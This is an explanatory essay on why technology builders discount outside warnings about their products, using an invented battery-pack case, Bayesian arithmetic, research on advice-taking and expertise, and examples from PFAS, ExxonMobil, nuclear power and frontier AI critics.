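# How technology insiders discount external warnings about their own products

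## What counts as discounting an outside warning

People who build a technology often hear from outsiders that it is dangerous. Around 1970 a few scientists told the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that it was too relaxed about radiation. Since 2023 a much larger group has warned AI companies that their products could lead to catastrophe. Outsiders have been right in some such cases and wrong in others. Whether the builders weighed the warnings fairly is a separate question and often harder to judge. Psychologists and management researchers have studied parts of this question, mostly under other names.

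In an invented case, an engineer at a company that sells home battery packs gets a letter from a campaigner who has spent years trying to get such batteries out of houses. She writes that the pack can catch fire if it charges in freezing weather, and she encloses the results of eleven tests. The engineer sees her name at the bottom, thinks "her again", and puts the letter in a folder without reading it.

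He may be right about the pack. Her tests may be worthless. But he has no idea whether they are, because he never looked.

A *builder*, or insider, is a person or organisation, including a government agency, that develops, sells or officially promotes a technology. An *outside warning* is a claim that a technology may cause serious harm, made by someone whose job is not to build, sell or promote it. *Discounting* means giving a warning less weight than its evidence warrants, for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. A *rebuttal* is an answer that addresses the warning's claims and evidence. The engineer discounted the letter, but he would have had the start of a rebuttal if he had chilled a pack to minus ten, charged it and seen nothing happen.

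A rebuttal can answer a specific claim without resolving the larger worry. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023), a study of the makers of PFAS (long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and some firefighting foams), describes an example from the early 1960s. A Canadian medical journal had published a report of a worker who allegedly died after smoking a cigarette contaminated with Teflon. DuPont, which made Teflon, disputed the death as a rumour, and the report's author retracted it. DuPont's reply counts as a rebuttal because it addressed the claim directly. It did not settle whether Teflon fumes could make people ill, and in 1965 other researchers blamed Teflon for an epidemic of "polymer fume fever".

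### Disagreement, concealment and assent without action

Builders can reject a warning, or seem to, without discounting it. The most common way is honest disagreement. The engineer might read the letter, decide that the campaigner tested damaged cells, and tell her so, while she thinks the damage was trivial. Competent people often read the same evidence differently. A rough check is to ask whether he would have answered the same way if the same eleven tests had come from the company's own laboratory. If so, he disagrees with the tests. If not, the campaigner's name affected his answer, and it then matters whether her name is evidence about the truth of the warning. A record of faking results would be a good reason to believe her less, but the fact that she campaigns against the product is a much weaker one.

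Concealment is a different failing, because the builder who conceals a danger already believes in it. Gaber and colleagues read 39 internal industry documents and concluded that PFAS manufacturers knew by 1970 that the chemicals were "highly toxic when inhaled", some forty years before the public health community did. The collection is small, and it came from a lawyer who had sued DuPont, so it is hardly a random sample of what the companies wrote. The record on oil is fuller. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the warming forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83% of the forecasts proved accurate, about as good as those of academic and government scientists, while the company's public statements cast doubt on climate models in general. (Two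 of the three researchers have given expert help to lawsuits over the oil industry's conduct. A reader who stops at that fact and skips the forecasts is doing what the engineer did.)

Those scientists gave the danger roughly the right weight. The failure was in what the company later told everyone else. Concealing a danger and discounting it call for different remedies. A law that forces companies to disclose known hazards can catch a company that hides one, but it does little about a builder who sincerely thinks there is nothing to disclose. One firm can do both, because its laboratory may believe a warning that its sales department has never taken seriously.

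A builder who accepts a warning and carries on anyway is not discounting it, though one might call his behavior worse. For example, an engineer reads a letter, agrees that the battery pack is a fire risk in the cold, and opens a ticket, but ships on the planned date because the launch is on Monday. He has judged the risk correctly, so the fault is only in his conduct.

Management researchers use the term "deaf effect" for cases in which the people in charge of a computing project fail to act on a report of serious trouble. *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) traces the phrase to a 2001 study of auditors who had found their organisations deaf to bad news. The term covers both managers who never believed the report and those who believed it but continued anyway.

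Cuellar's own experiment helps to distinguish discounting a warning from assenting to it without acting. He asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who has just heard of serious problems and must either launch the system or hold it back for testing. He varied how credible the person reporting the problems was, and whether reporting them was that person's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the report was. That judgment and the students' appetite for risk then influenced their decision. A warning can therefore fail because the student discounts it as irrelevant, or because the student takes it seriously but accepts the risk and launches anyway.

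In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014) also found this pattern, using a laboratory experiment and interviews or other qualitative material. People disregarded bad news when the reporter lacked credibility or had not been assigned to report it, because the message then seemed less relevant and the risk smaller. This suggests that people can discount a warning without feeling that they are dismissing it, since it may simply not seem to matter much.

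Only part of this is evidence of a fault, though. Trusting a credible source more than a dubious one is sensible. The finding about roles is more troubling, since a software bug is equally real whoever reports it, although an official auditor may have looked harder. The reporters in these experiments also worked in or around the project, so they were not strangers.

### Inside and outside are matters of degree

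Salary, technical knowledge, access to unpublished data, and a share in the enterprise's reputation can each make a person an insider. A person may have some of these without the others, so not everyone is clearly an insider or an outsider.

A scientist who takes the builder's money and later criticizes the builder can still count as an outsider. The standard example is John Gofman, whom the Atomic Energy Commission funded to study radiation before he attacked its safety standards. He had access to the Commission's data, but his task was to study harm, so his warnings count as outside ones. An employee who resigns is a stranger case. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, knew as much the day after he left as the day before. Yet by the definition above, his leaving would have turned the same warning from an inside one into an outside one. An academic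 who has never worked in the industry is an outsider on every count, but she may not know what the builder's own tests have found.

The definition uses employment to separate insiders from outsiders because it is easy to check, but builders seem to respond to whose side the messenger appears to be on. Keil, Nuijten and Commandeur (2016) ran two experiments with risk warnings about computing projects. When people saw the messenger as a partner, they found the warning more relevant, perceived a higher risk and were less willing to continue than when they saw an opponent. The gap was wider among people who felt they had a lot of control over the project, and narrower when the choice was about losses instead of gains. Two experiments aren't enough to assume the same holds for larger technologies, but if it does, a friendly academic may get a better hearing than a hostile former colleague who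 knows far more.

### Four outcomes, and why they mislead

A builder can heed or dismiss a warning, and the danger may or may not be real, so the battery company's case has four possible outcomes.

| | The pack is a fire risk | The pack is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The company heeds the letter** | It fixes the fault. No house burns, and some people later wonder what the fuss was about. | It pays for a recall it did not need. |
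| **The company dismisses the letter** | Houses burn. | Nothing happens, and the engineer looks shrewd. |

Ignored warnings that prove true leave more records than those that prove false. When houses burn, lawyers and official inquiries follow, and then historians. Hardly anyone opens an inquiry into a decision that turned out well, as Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. A collection of famous ignored warnings is therefore mostly a collection of true ones, and we cannot use it to estimate how often builders who ignore warnings are wrong.

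A second difficulty is that the engineer who filed the letter unread could end up in either of the bottom two boxes, depending on the chemistry of a battery he never tested. He did the same thing in both cases, so calling him negligent if houses burn and sensible if they don't would mean judging him by luck.

People judge decisions partly by how they happen to turn out. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but had an 8% chance of killing him. The students rated the decision to operate on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. The odds were the same in both versions, and the students knew them. Twenty students is a tiny sample, but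 Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people and found a larger gap, with averages of 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Even the few dozen participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the successful operation higher. The replication used a single scenario, and neither experiment included people who heard no outcome, so we cannot say whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

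Hindsight bias is a related error in judging probability. Once people know how something ended, they tend to think that ending was more likely than it looked beforehand. The classic experiment is in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. He gave readers a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Readers who were told no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who were told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Hearing an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 such comparisons, some of which used false endings, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

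Readers' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who thought the British had won found the remark that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses highly relevant, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won found it rather irrelevant. This finding bears most directly on warnings. The campaigner's letter is one of a pile of complaints before a fire, many of them mistaken, but afterwards people remember only that letter and find it incredible that the engineer missed it.

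Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's finding of hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found no difference in their main analysis, though a small effect appeared when they pooled all their comparisons afterwards. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reviews findings of the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. It seems reasonable to believe that the bias exists but to be unsure of its size, particularly for short written stories about distant wars. The case for ignoring outcomes does not depend on the bias, because the engineer's luck would be irrelevant to the quality of his judgement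 even if nobody misremembered a probability.

According to the same review, telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might. For a historical case, that means setting out what the builder had in hand on the day of the reply, including the evidence that pointed the other way. It also means including what the builder could easily have learned, because otherwise anyone could excuse ignoring a warning by leaving the letter unopened. The engineer did not know about the eleven tests but could easily have learned about them, since they were in the envelope.

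Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that when we cannot see what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive us. This fits cases where a company conceals what it knew fairly well. A company can also learn more from a run of similar cases than from a single one. If the battery company has dismissed ten letters about fires and six proved right, it should change how it reads the eleventh.

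### Frontier AI and the usual replies

The worst outcomes that critics of artificial intelligence describe have not happened, so nobody can settle the argument by looking at results. Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Critics warn them that these models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack vital computer networks. They also warn that developers could lose control of a system more capable than themselves, which some critics think could kill everyone. Two public documents made these warnings widely known in 2023. The *pause letter*, from the Future of Life Institute, asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The *extinction statement*, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and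 nuclear war. The heads of several AI companies signed the extinction statement and kept building, so some of what looks like discounting in this industry may come from people who accept the warning but don't act on it.

Builders in very different industries have given their critics the same five replies. Any of the five may be true of a particular critic, and some may occasionally bear on how far to believe that critic, but a builder can give any of them without examining the warning itself. The *standing objection* is that the critic lacks the technical knowledge or credentials to be heard. *Labelling* puts the critic in a disreputable class. In AI the usual label is "doomer", a mostly dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Not-invented-here* is a negative attitude to knowledge because it comes from outside one's own group,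 field or organisation. The *necessity appeal* is that the technology must go ahead whatever the critic has found, because it is inevitable, because rivals would build it, or because stopping would ruin the business. The *motive charge* is that the critic warns for money, status or power and so need not be believed.

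## How much weight an outside warning deserves

To say that the engineer gave the letter too little weight, we need some idea of how much it deserved. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem that shows how far a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 2% chance, for instance, means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is then a single multiplication:

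odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose that 2% of designs for home battery packs have a serious defect, and that critics would warn about 60% of the defective designs but only 10% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. A warning therefore raises the odds that a design has a serious defect from 1:49 to 6:49, which is a probability of about 11%.

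For example, 20 out of 1,000 designs might have a defect. If critics warn about 12 of those and 98 of the 980 sound designs, then 12 of their 110 warnings are right.

An engineer who says the letter is probably wrong is correct, but a defect is now more than five times as likely as it was before the letter arrived. Whether that matters depends on what he can do about it and what it would cost. Suppose pausing sales to rework the pack would cost the company 1 unit and, if the defect exists, prevent a loss of 20. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a defect is more than 1 in 20, or 5%. The chance is now 11%, so the company should pause.

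Suppose the engineer thinks that people like the campaigner would write such letters almost regardless of the facts, so he sets the ratio at 1.5. His odds become 1.5 to 49, a chance of about 3%, and he keeps selling. He may agree with everyone else about how common defects are and how much harm a fire would do, and differ only about how strongly a critic's warning counts as evidence. If he has no good reason for choosing 1.5, he has discounted the warning enough to change his decision.

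A company that paused after all 110 warnings would spend 110 units and avert losses of 240. Ninety-eight of those pauses would look like a waste of money, but the company would still end up 130 units ahead of one that ignored every warning.

Some builders who keep selling have made no mistake. An engineer with good evidence that only 0.2% of designs like his are defective can accept the ratio of 6 in full and still put the chance of a defect at about 1.2%, well under the threshold. He disagrees about the starting odds, and his own tests may justify that. But he shouldn't also dismiss the letter because he believes the pack is safe, since the starting odds already include that belief. The ratio depends on how often the critic would write such a letter about a bad pack compared with a good one.

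### When a heavy discount is right

A warning from a critic who warns about everything has a likelihood ratio of 1. She would have written whether or not the battery pack was dangerous, so her warning doesn't change the odds that it is. The campaigner in the battery example may be close to this, since she wants all such batteries out of houses. If so, the engineer can reasonably ignore the fact that she wrote.

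The tester's dislike of the pack doesn't justify ignoring her eleven tests, because they are separate evidence with their own likelihood ratio. Her dislike can't make a sound pack catch fire at minus ten. She could have faked the results, or run two hundred tests and sent only the worst eleven. In the second case the results might mean very little, and the engineer could find out by asking how many tests she ran.

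Warning often is not the same as warning indiscriminately. A critic who warns about 90% of bad designs and 15% of good ones raises more false alarms than the critics in the first example, but her ratio is also 6. (How often real warnings prove false is a matter for the historical record.)

The number of critics can also mislead. A second letter might come from a fire laboratory that has never heard of the campaigner and has tested its own packs. If this warning also has a ratio of 6, multiplying the two ratios raises the odds to 36 to 49, and the chance of a defect is about 42%. If the second letter just copies the first under a new signature, the chance is still 11%. An open letter with a thousand names may therefore amount to one warning if the signatories all rely on the same argument and none has checked it.

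Most signatures fall somewhere between these cases. The weight of a second signature depends on how much more likely that person is to sign if the danger is real than if it is not, given that the first letter already exists. Someone who reads the campaigner's letter with moderate care might sign nine times in ten if the pack is defective and six times in ten if it is sound. That signature multiplies the odds of a defect by 1.5 and raises the chance to about 16%. Even separate experiments may not be fully independent, for example if two laboratories bought their cells from the same damaged batch.

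Builders should count their own reassurances the same way. Ten internal safety reviews that all depend on one supplier's data are closer to one independent review than to ten.

### How people weigh advice

Psychologists have not measured how builders apply likelihood ratios to warnings, but they have measured how far people move towards someone else's opinion. In the standard experiment a participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance that the participant moves:

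weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For example, someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, hears an adviser say 1830, and changes the guess to 1880. The guess has moved 25 of the 75 years toward the adviser's answer, so the person gave the advice a weight of one third.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that participants gave their own opinions more weight than their advisers'. Participants could tell good advisers from poor ones, but they discounted both. The researchers called this *egocentric discounting* and suggested that it happens because people know their own reasons for an opinion but cannot see the adviser's. They also found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. If that holds for critics of technology, one false alarm could hurt a critic's reputation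 more than one accurate warning helps it.

In a follow-up study, *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them estimates drawn at random from other students, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so it would have been sensible to weight the advice and their own estimates about equally. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight would have been 0.44.

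Participants gave the advice too little weight, but their average error still fell from about 56 years to 45. Raising every weight by the missing 0.17 would have improved accuracy by only another 3 to 6%, a difference that could have been chance. Most of the benefit came from considering the second opinion at all. An engineer who underrates the letter may therefore still get much of its benefit, provided they read it. Underrating it matters more when the choice is whether to pause, because a small error near the threshold can reverse the decision.

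Students who knew more gave advice less weight. The more accurate half gave it a weight of 0.20, and the rest gave it 0.33. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a person who is more accurate than the typical adviser should rely less on advice. In a second experiment, with 48 people, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the participant's first guess. The knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.33 to nearby advice but only 0.17 to distant advice, while the others showed no such decline. An expert builder who hears that the product is far more dangerous than he believes is in roughly the same position as the knowledgeable participants who received distant advice.

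Discounting advice that is far from one's own view can be reasonable, because a wild claim is some evidence that the person making it is unreliable. The evidence that people discount such advice is mixed. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Context of advice* describes one set of experiments in which distant advice had more influence and others in which moderately distant advice had the most.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), the largest summary of this research, pooled 346 results from 17,296 people and found that they gave advice an average weight of 39%. The average was 48% when the adviser's description suggested good advice, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested poor advice. The researchers found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

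Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational weight, which makes 39% look like a moderate failing. But Jaquiery points out that equal weight is correct only if the adviser is exactly as reliable as the person receiving the advice. An expert's estimate would deserve more than 50%, and a random number generator's would deserve no weight at all. Yet in an experiment Jaquiery describes, Schultze and colleagues (2017) found that people gave some weight even to estimates labelled as randomly generated, so people can evidently overrate bad advice as well as underrate good advice.

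More recent work avoids the problem by calculating the right weight for each decision. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers compared each final answer with the best answer Bayes' rule could give from the same information. Participants had no reputation to defend or grudge against a campaigner, and they did rely more on better advisers. But they still gave too much weight to their own judgement, even in the experiment where the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were, and they missed the most potential benefit when the adviser was good.

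The quality of people's own ideas does not easily explain why they discount advice. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche and colleagues (2018) secretly swapped participants' first estimates with the advice. Participants then favoured the estimate they wrongly believed was theirs and discounted the one they had actually made.

People also give too little weight to additional advisers. In an experiment by Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), which Jaquiery reviews, participants discounted the advice of eight people about as much as that of two. Treating eight independent warnings this way would be a serious mistake, worse than underweighting a single critic, though it would be right if all eight were copies of one opinion.

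### From the laboratory to the company

Unlike a battery company, a student guessing dates has no product to sell, sees only a number without reasons or test results, and soon forgets the task. We also can't use the 39% weight as a likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, because it measures how far someone moves from one estimate toward another.

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies. The laboratory studies mostly examine what people do with advice. The much smaller literature on real organisations, with 22 articles in the review, mainly examines when managers seek advice and from whom. There is therefore little direct evidence on what managers do with unsolicited advice, which includes most outside warnings.

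The same review gives a reason to expect less discounting in companies. When people choose between options instead of estimating a number, the evidence for egocentric discounting is weaker, and they sometimes trust advisers more than the advisers' records justify. Deciding whether to pause sales of a product is a choice between options.

Other findings suggest that insiders discount outside warnings more. People take less advice when they feel powerful, when they are confident and when they decide as part of a group, and senior people at a technology company often meet all three conditions. The finding about power has some support outside the laboratory. In See and colleagues (2011), one of the studies in the review, professionals who described themselves as powerful were less likely to use advice, according to their coworkers' ratings. Managers also often prefer advisers from inside the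 organisation, though this may be because insiders know more about the business.

The usual measure of how much weight people give advice may also miss the worst reactions. Bailey and colleagues note that researchers normally record a weight of zero when a participant moves away from the advice, so a builder who became more stubborn after a warning would look the same in the data as one who ignored it.

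On the other hand, caution can be more sensible in a company than in a laboratory. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of his thesis, Jaquiery argues that participants bring habits from a world in which trusting people too much can be very harmful. A battery maker has reason to be suspicious if competitors might send it false test results, a risk Yaniv's students didn't face. Builders, like other people, probably tend to give their own views too much weight, but we can't use the laboratory averages to estimate how much.

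### If nobody knows the ratio

The engineer might reasonably object that the 60% and 10% figures are made up and that he has no way to find the real ones. This is largely true. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) says that researchers have a limited understanding of the best weight to give advice, even for simple estimation tasks.

Even if he declines to name a ratio, he acts as though it were too low to matter if he files the letter and changes nothing. He rarely needs an exact figure. If the starting chance of a defect is 2% and his threshold for pausing is 5%, he should pause if the ratio is above about 2.6, so he only has to decide whether such a letter is at least 2.6 times as likely to come when the pack is defective as when it isn't. Past letters about similar products, and what became of them, may help him decide.

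Sometimes the plausible range runs from 1.5 to 6 and the arithmetic doesn't settle the matter. Then it makes sense to look for better evidence. Suppose a cold-chamber test fails 90% of defective packs and 5% of sound ones. The table shows how the test would affect the views of two engineers who disagree about the letter.

| | Chance of a defect before the test | If the pack fails | If the pack passes |
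|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer who uses a ratio of 6** | 11% | 69% | 1.3% |
| **Engineer who uses a ratio of 1.5** | 3% | 36% | 0.3% |

Both should pause if the pack fails the test and carry on if it passes, so their disagreement about the campaigner no longer matters. Even the sceptic should be willing to give up nearly half a unit for this test, although he would not give up a whole unit for a pause. It takes less to justify checking a warning than acting on it, and even less to justify reading one.

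### If the claimed loss is enormous

Another objection is that the threshold gives too much power to anyone who predicts a large enough disaster, since it seems to let them stop any project. If the possible loss is a million units instead of 20, a pause that loses 1 unit is justified whenever the chance of disaster is above one in a million.

A warning that was equally likely whether or not the product is dangerous has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the company no reason to change its decision, however large the possible loss. If the company had good reason to continue before the warning, it still does. If it already believed there was a 2% chance of losing a million units, its own estimate was reason enough to stop before the warning arrived, whatever it thought of the critic.

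The size of the loss is also a claim that needs evidence. A battery can burn down a house, but a critic who says it could burn down the city needs a much better argument. Until she has one, the engineer should treat her claim as less likely than a claim about a house. If the claimed loss is a thousand times greater but a thousand times less likely, the expected loss is the same.

The calculation also assumes that pausing would work. If a pause had only a one-in-four chance of averting the loss of 20, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%. Pausing can also do harm, for instance by delaying a medicine, and the calculation should count that harm against pausing.

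These replies do not fully answer the objection. When the chance of harm is around one in a billion, nobody can tell an estimate from a guess, and a builder may fairly refuse to base a decision on a guess multiplied by an enormous number. This matters most for warnings about AI, because some critics say it could kill everyone. The objection applies to those warnings only if the chance really is that small, and a builder cannot show that it is by pointing to the size of the claimed loss.

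## The objection that critics lack technical standing

The engineer who filed the letter might say that the campaigner has never built a battery, so her opinion of his is worth very little. Builders of much bigger things have said the same. Defenders of nuclear power said it about the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose best-known reactor critics were not reactor engineers, and some AI developers said it about people who signed the pause letter. Written out as an argument, the standing objection goes like this:

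1. Judging this risk takes expertise in building the technology.
2. The critic lacks that expertise.
3. So the critic's claim deserves little weight.

The objection is reasonable, since few people would trust a stranger over the designer on whether a bridge will hold. But the stranger may have spent thirty years inspecting bridges, have a photograph of a crack, or be asking about something the designer never studied.

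### Building a thing and knowing what it does

The people who build a product may know less about its dangers than some outsiders do. A battery engineer knows how to pack more charge into a cell, but a fire investigator may well know more about what happens when someone leaves the pack in a freezing shed, beside a tin of paint, on another brand's charger. That risk depends partly on how people store and use batteries. Similarly, a chemist can make a drug without knowing how it affects a pregnancy, and a programmer can write the software that orders a news feed without knowing much about fourteen-year-olds. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a product, the people who know most about that danger may be those who investigate crime.

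In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) ask whose technical advice should count when a government has to make a decision before scientists agree. They distinguish contributory from interactional expertise. A person with *contributory expertise* knows enough to add to a field. A person with *interactional expertise* knows enough to hold an interesting conversation with people in the field, but could not do their work. Collins and Evans think that expertise comes mostly from experience and that certificates are a poor guide to it.

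Collins and Evans's main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater move on those hills, and they had grazed sheep near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans judge that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice.

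This argument supports fewer critics than it may seem to. The farmers were a small group with unusual knowledge, and nothing in the case suggests that the general public shared it. Collins and Evans also deny that scientists have any special authority outside their own specialism. A petition signed by a thousand professors therefore gains no authority from their title if most of them work in other fields. Similarly, a doctorate in chemistry gives a builder no special authority on birds.

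Another of their points supports the builder's objection. People just outside a specialist circle tend to be more certain than the people in it, because they hear a simplified version and miss the arguments. A critic who has read only summaries may therefore be too certain, but so may an engineer who has learned about house fires only from a slide.

Critics and builders can understand each other if either side learns the other's language. The Cumbrian farmers did not need to talk like radiation scientists, provided that the scientists were willing to learn from them. A company that receives a warning in unfamiliar terms can usually afford to have someone translate it.

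Judging some risks requires a builder's knowledge, especially when the evidence is inside the product and the company has not published it. That knowledge may matter less in the argument over AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about whether AI threatens human existence rarely disagreed about current facts. They differed mainly over forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system indefinitely, agreed about the present state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

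People who build a technology have the clearest advantage over its critics on current facts, but that advantage matters less because the two sides mostly disagree about other things. It still counts for something, since someone who trains AI models may also be better at predicting the next one. The guests on one podcast also may not be typical of anyone else.

### Who decides who is an expert

The people who build a product often decide whether its critics are qualified. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term *boundary-work* for how scientists pick out certain features of science to set themselves apart from other people. He found that they do this to expand into areas claimed by other professions, to exclude rivals with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur", and to avoid blame or outside control. He expected other professions to do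 the same.

Insiders tend to change what counts as technical standing depending on who is criticizing them. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public money for science, had to compete with both the Church and practical engineers. He stressed that science was useful and based on observation when arguing against the Church, and that it was theoretical and pure when arguing against the engineers. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty, since science is all of those things. People who build a product can do the same without noticing. A battery engineer may dismiss a campaigner because she is not a chemist, and then dismiss a chemist on the grounds that academics have never had to ship a product.

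Boundary-work can also exclude people who deserve it. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. The city's anatomists said only trained people could judge claims about the brain. Combe told his audiences to look at nature and decide for themselves. The anatomists won, and Combe never got the university chair he wanted or a section of his own in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

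Phrenology was wrong, but the anatomists' side answered it in two different ways. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to find one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology, which was an objection about standing. Hamilton also tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, a part of the brain that Combe linked to sexual activity, is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. That rebuttal would have been just as good if Combe had held the chair. Some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the anatomist who founded phrenology, entered respectable physiology even though the phrenologists themselves did not, so a profession can be right to keep a group out and still adopt some of its ideas.

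When builders dismiss critics for lacking technical experience, one way to check whether they are applying a real standard is to see whether they also apply it to admirers. An engineer who rejects a warning about his battery because the critic has never built one should also discount a magazine's rave review if the reviewer has never built one.

"Standing" can also mean a right to object, which does not depend on expertise. Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have every right to a say in what happened to their sheep, though the farmers would still have all the knowledge. Similarly, someone living next to a shed full of batteries may deserve an answer without knowing anything about batteries.

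### If the critic really is an amateur

If a campaigner knows nothing about batteries, an engineer has to decide how much less to believe her. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) deals with arguments that attack the person making a claim. Walton thinks they are often reasonable, for example when a lawyer questions whether a witness is trustworthy. He suggests asking whether the attack has evidence behind it, whether it is relevant, and whether the attacker wants us to reject the claim outright or only give it less weight. The usual mistake is to reject a claim outright because of a flaw in the speaker, who may have offered other evidence for it.

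Walton's example includes an objection to a critic's standing. A New York chef had supported a boycott of Canadian snow crab to protest seal hunting, and the president of a Newfoundland fishing union replied that such celebrities "know nothing about the seal hunt". This reply would have seriously damaged the chef's case if he had claimed to know from experience how hunters kill seals, but if he had been relying on a vet's report, the union would have needed to address the report.

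*Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* treats doubt about a speaker's credibility as a reply to a claim that rests on the speaker's word, but not to an argument. When a critic says only "trust me, this is dangerous", her expertise is most of the evidence. Jurors often have to take an expert's word in this way. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges, lawyers and jurors can often spot a witness who has strayed outside his field by checking credentials and track record, and that judges should keep such witnesses from testifying as experts. A company with a laboratory and a copy of the test results is much better able than a juror to check the claim itself.

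Competence still matters when the critic supplies evidence, because an amateur can do a test badly. In the cold-chamber test from the earlier example, 90% of defective packs and 5% of sound ones fail, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the chance of a defect from 2% to about 27%. If a clumsy tester damages half the packs she handles, and damaged packs always fail, she will see failures in 95% of defective packs and about 53% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio then drops to 1.8, and a failure raises the chance of a defect only to about 3.6%, below the 5% at which the company should pause sales.

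An engineer may reasonably suspect that an amateur is more likely than a professional laboratory to test a product clumsily, but he can check by reading how she did the tests, calling her or repeating one himself.

### Trespassing in both directions

Builders' best defence of this objection comes from philosophy. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Ballantyne describes experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested high doses and did not find the promised effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

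Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser judges questions in another field while lacking one or both. He may defend himself by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that his own evidence already settles the matter, or that his skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks trespassers can seldom justify any of these defenses. He reads the wider research on skill transfer as showing that people often have trouble applying their skills in a new field, and that those who fail often believe they have succeeded. Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth.

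A critic's lack of technical standing is a good reason to be wary when a famous physicist announces that a technology will ruin us. His fame is little evidence that he understands the subject, yet it may persuade many people, and specialists may have to spend months correcting him.

Many questions about risk belong to several fields at once. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on machine learning, but also on computer security, biology, economics and politics, and nobody is an expert in all of these. A developer who confidently predicts that society will adapt to his product is as far outside his expertise as a sociologist who confidently predicts what the next model will be able to do. Ballantyne's argument gives both of them reason to be less sure, so developers can't use it to discount only the sociologist.

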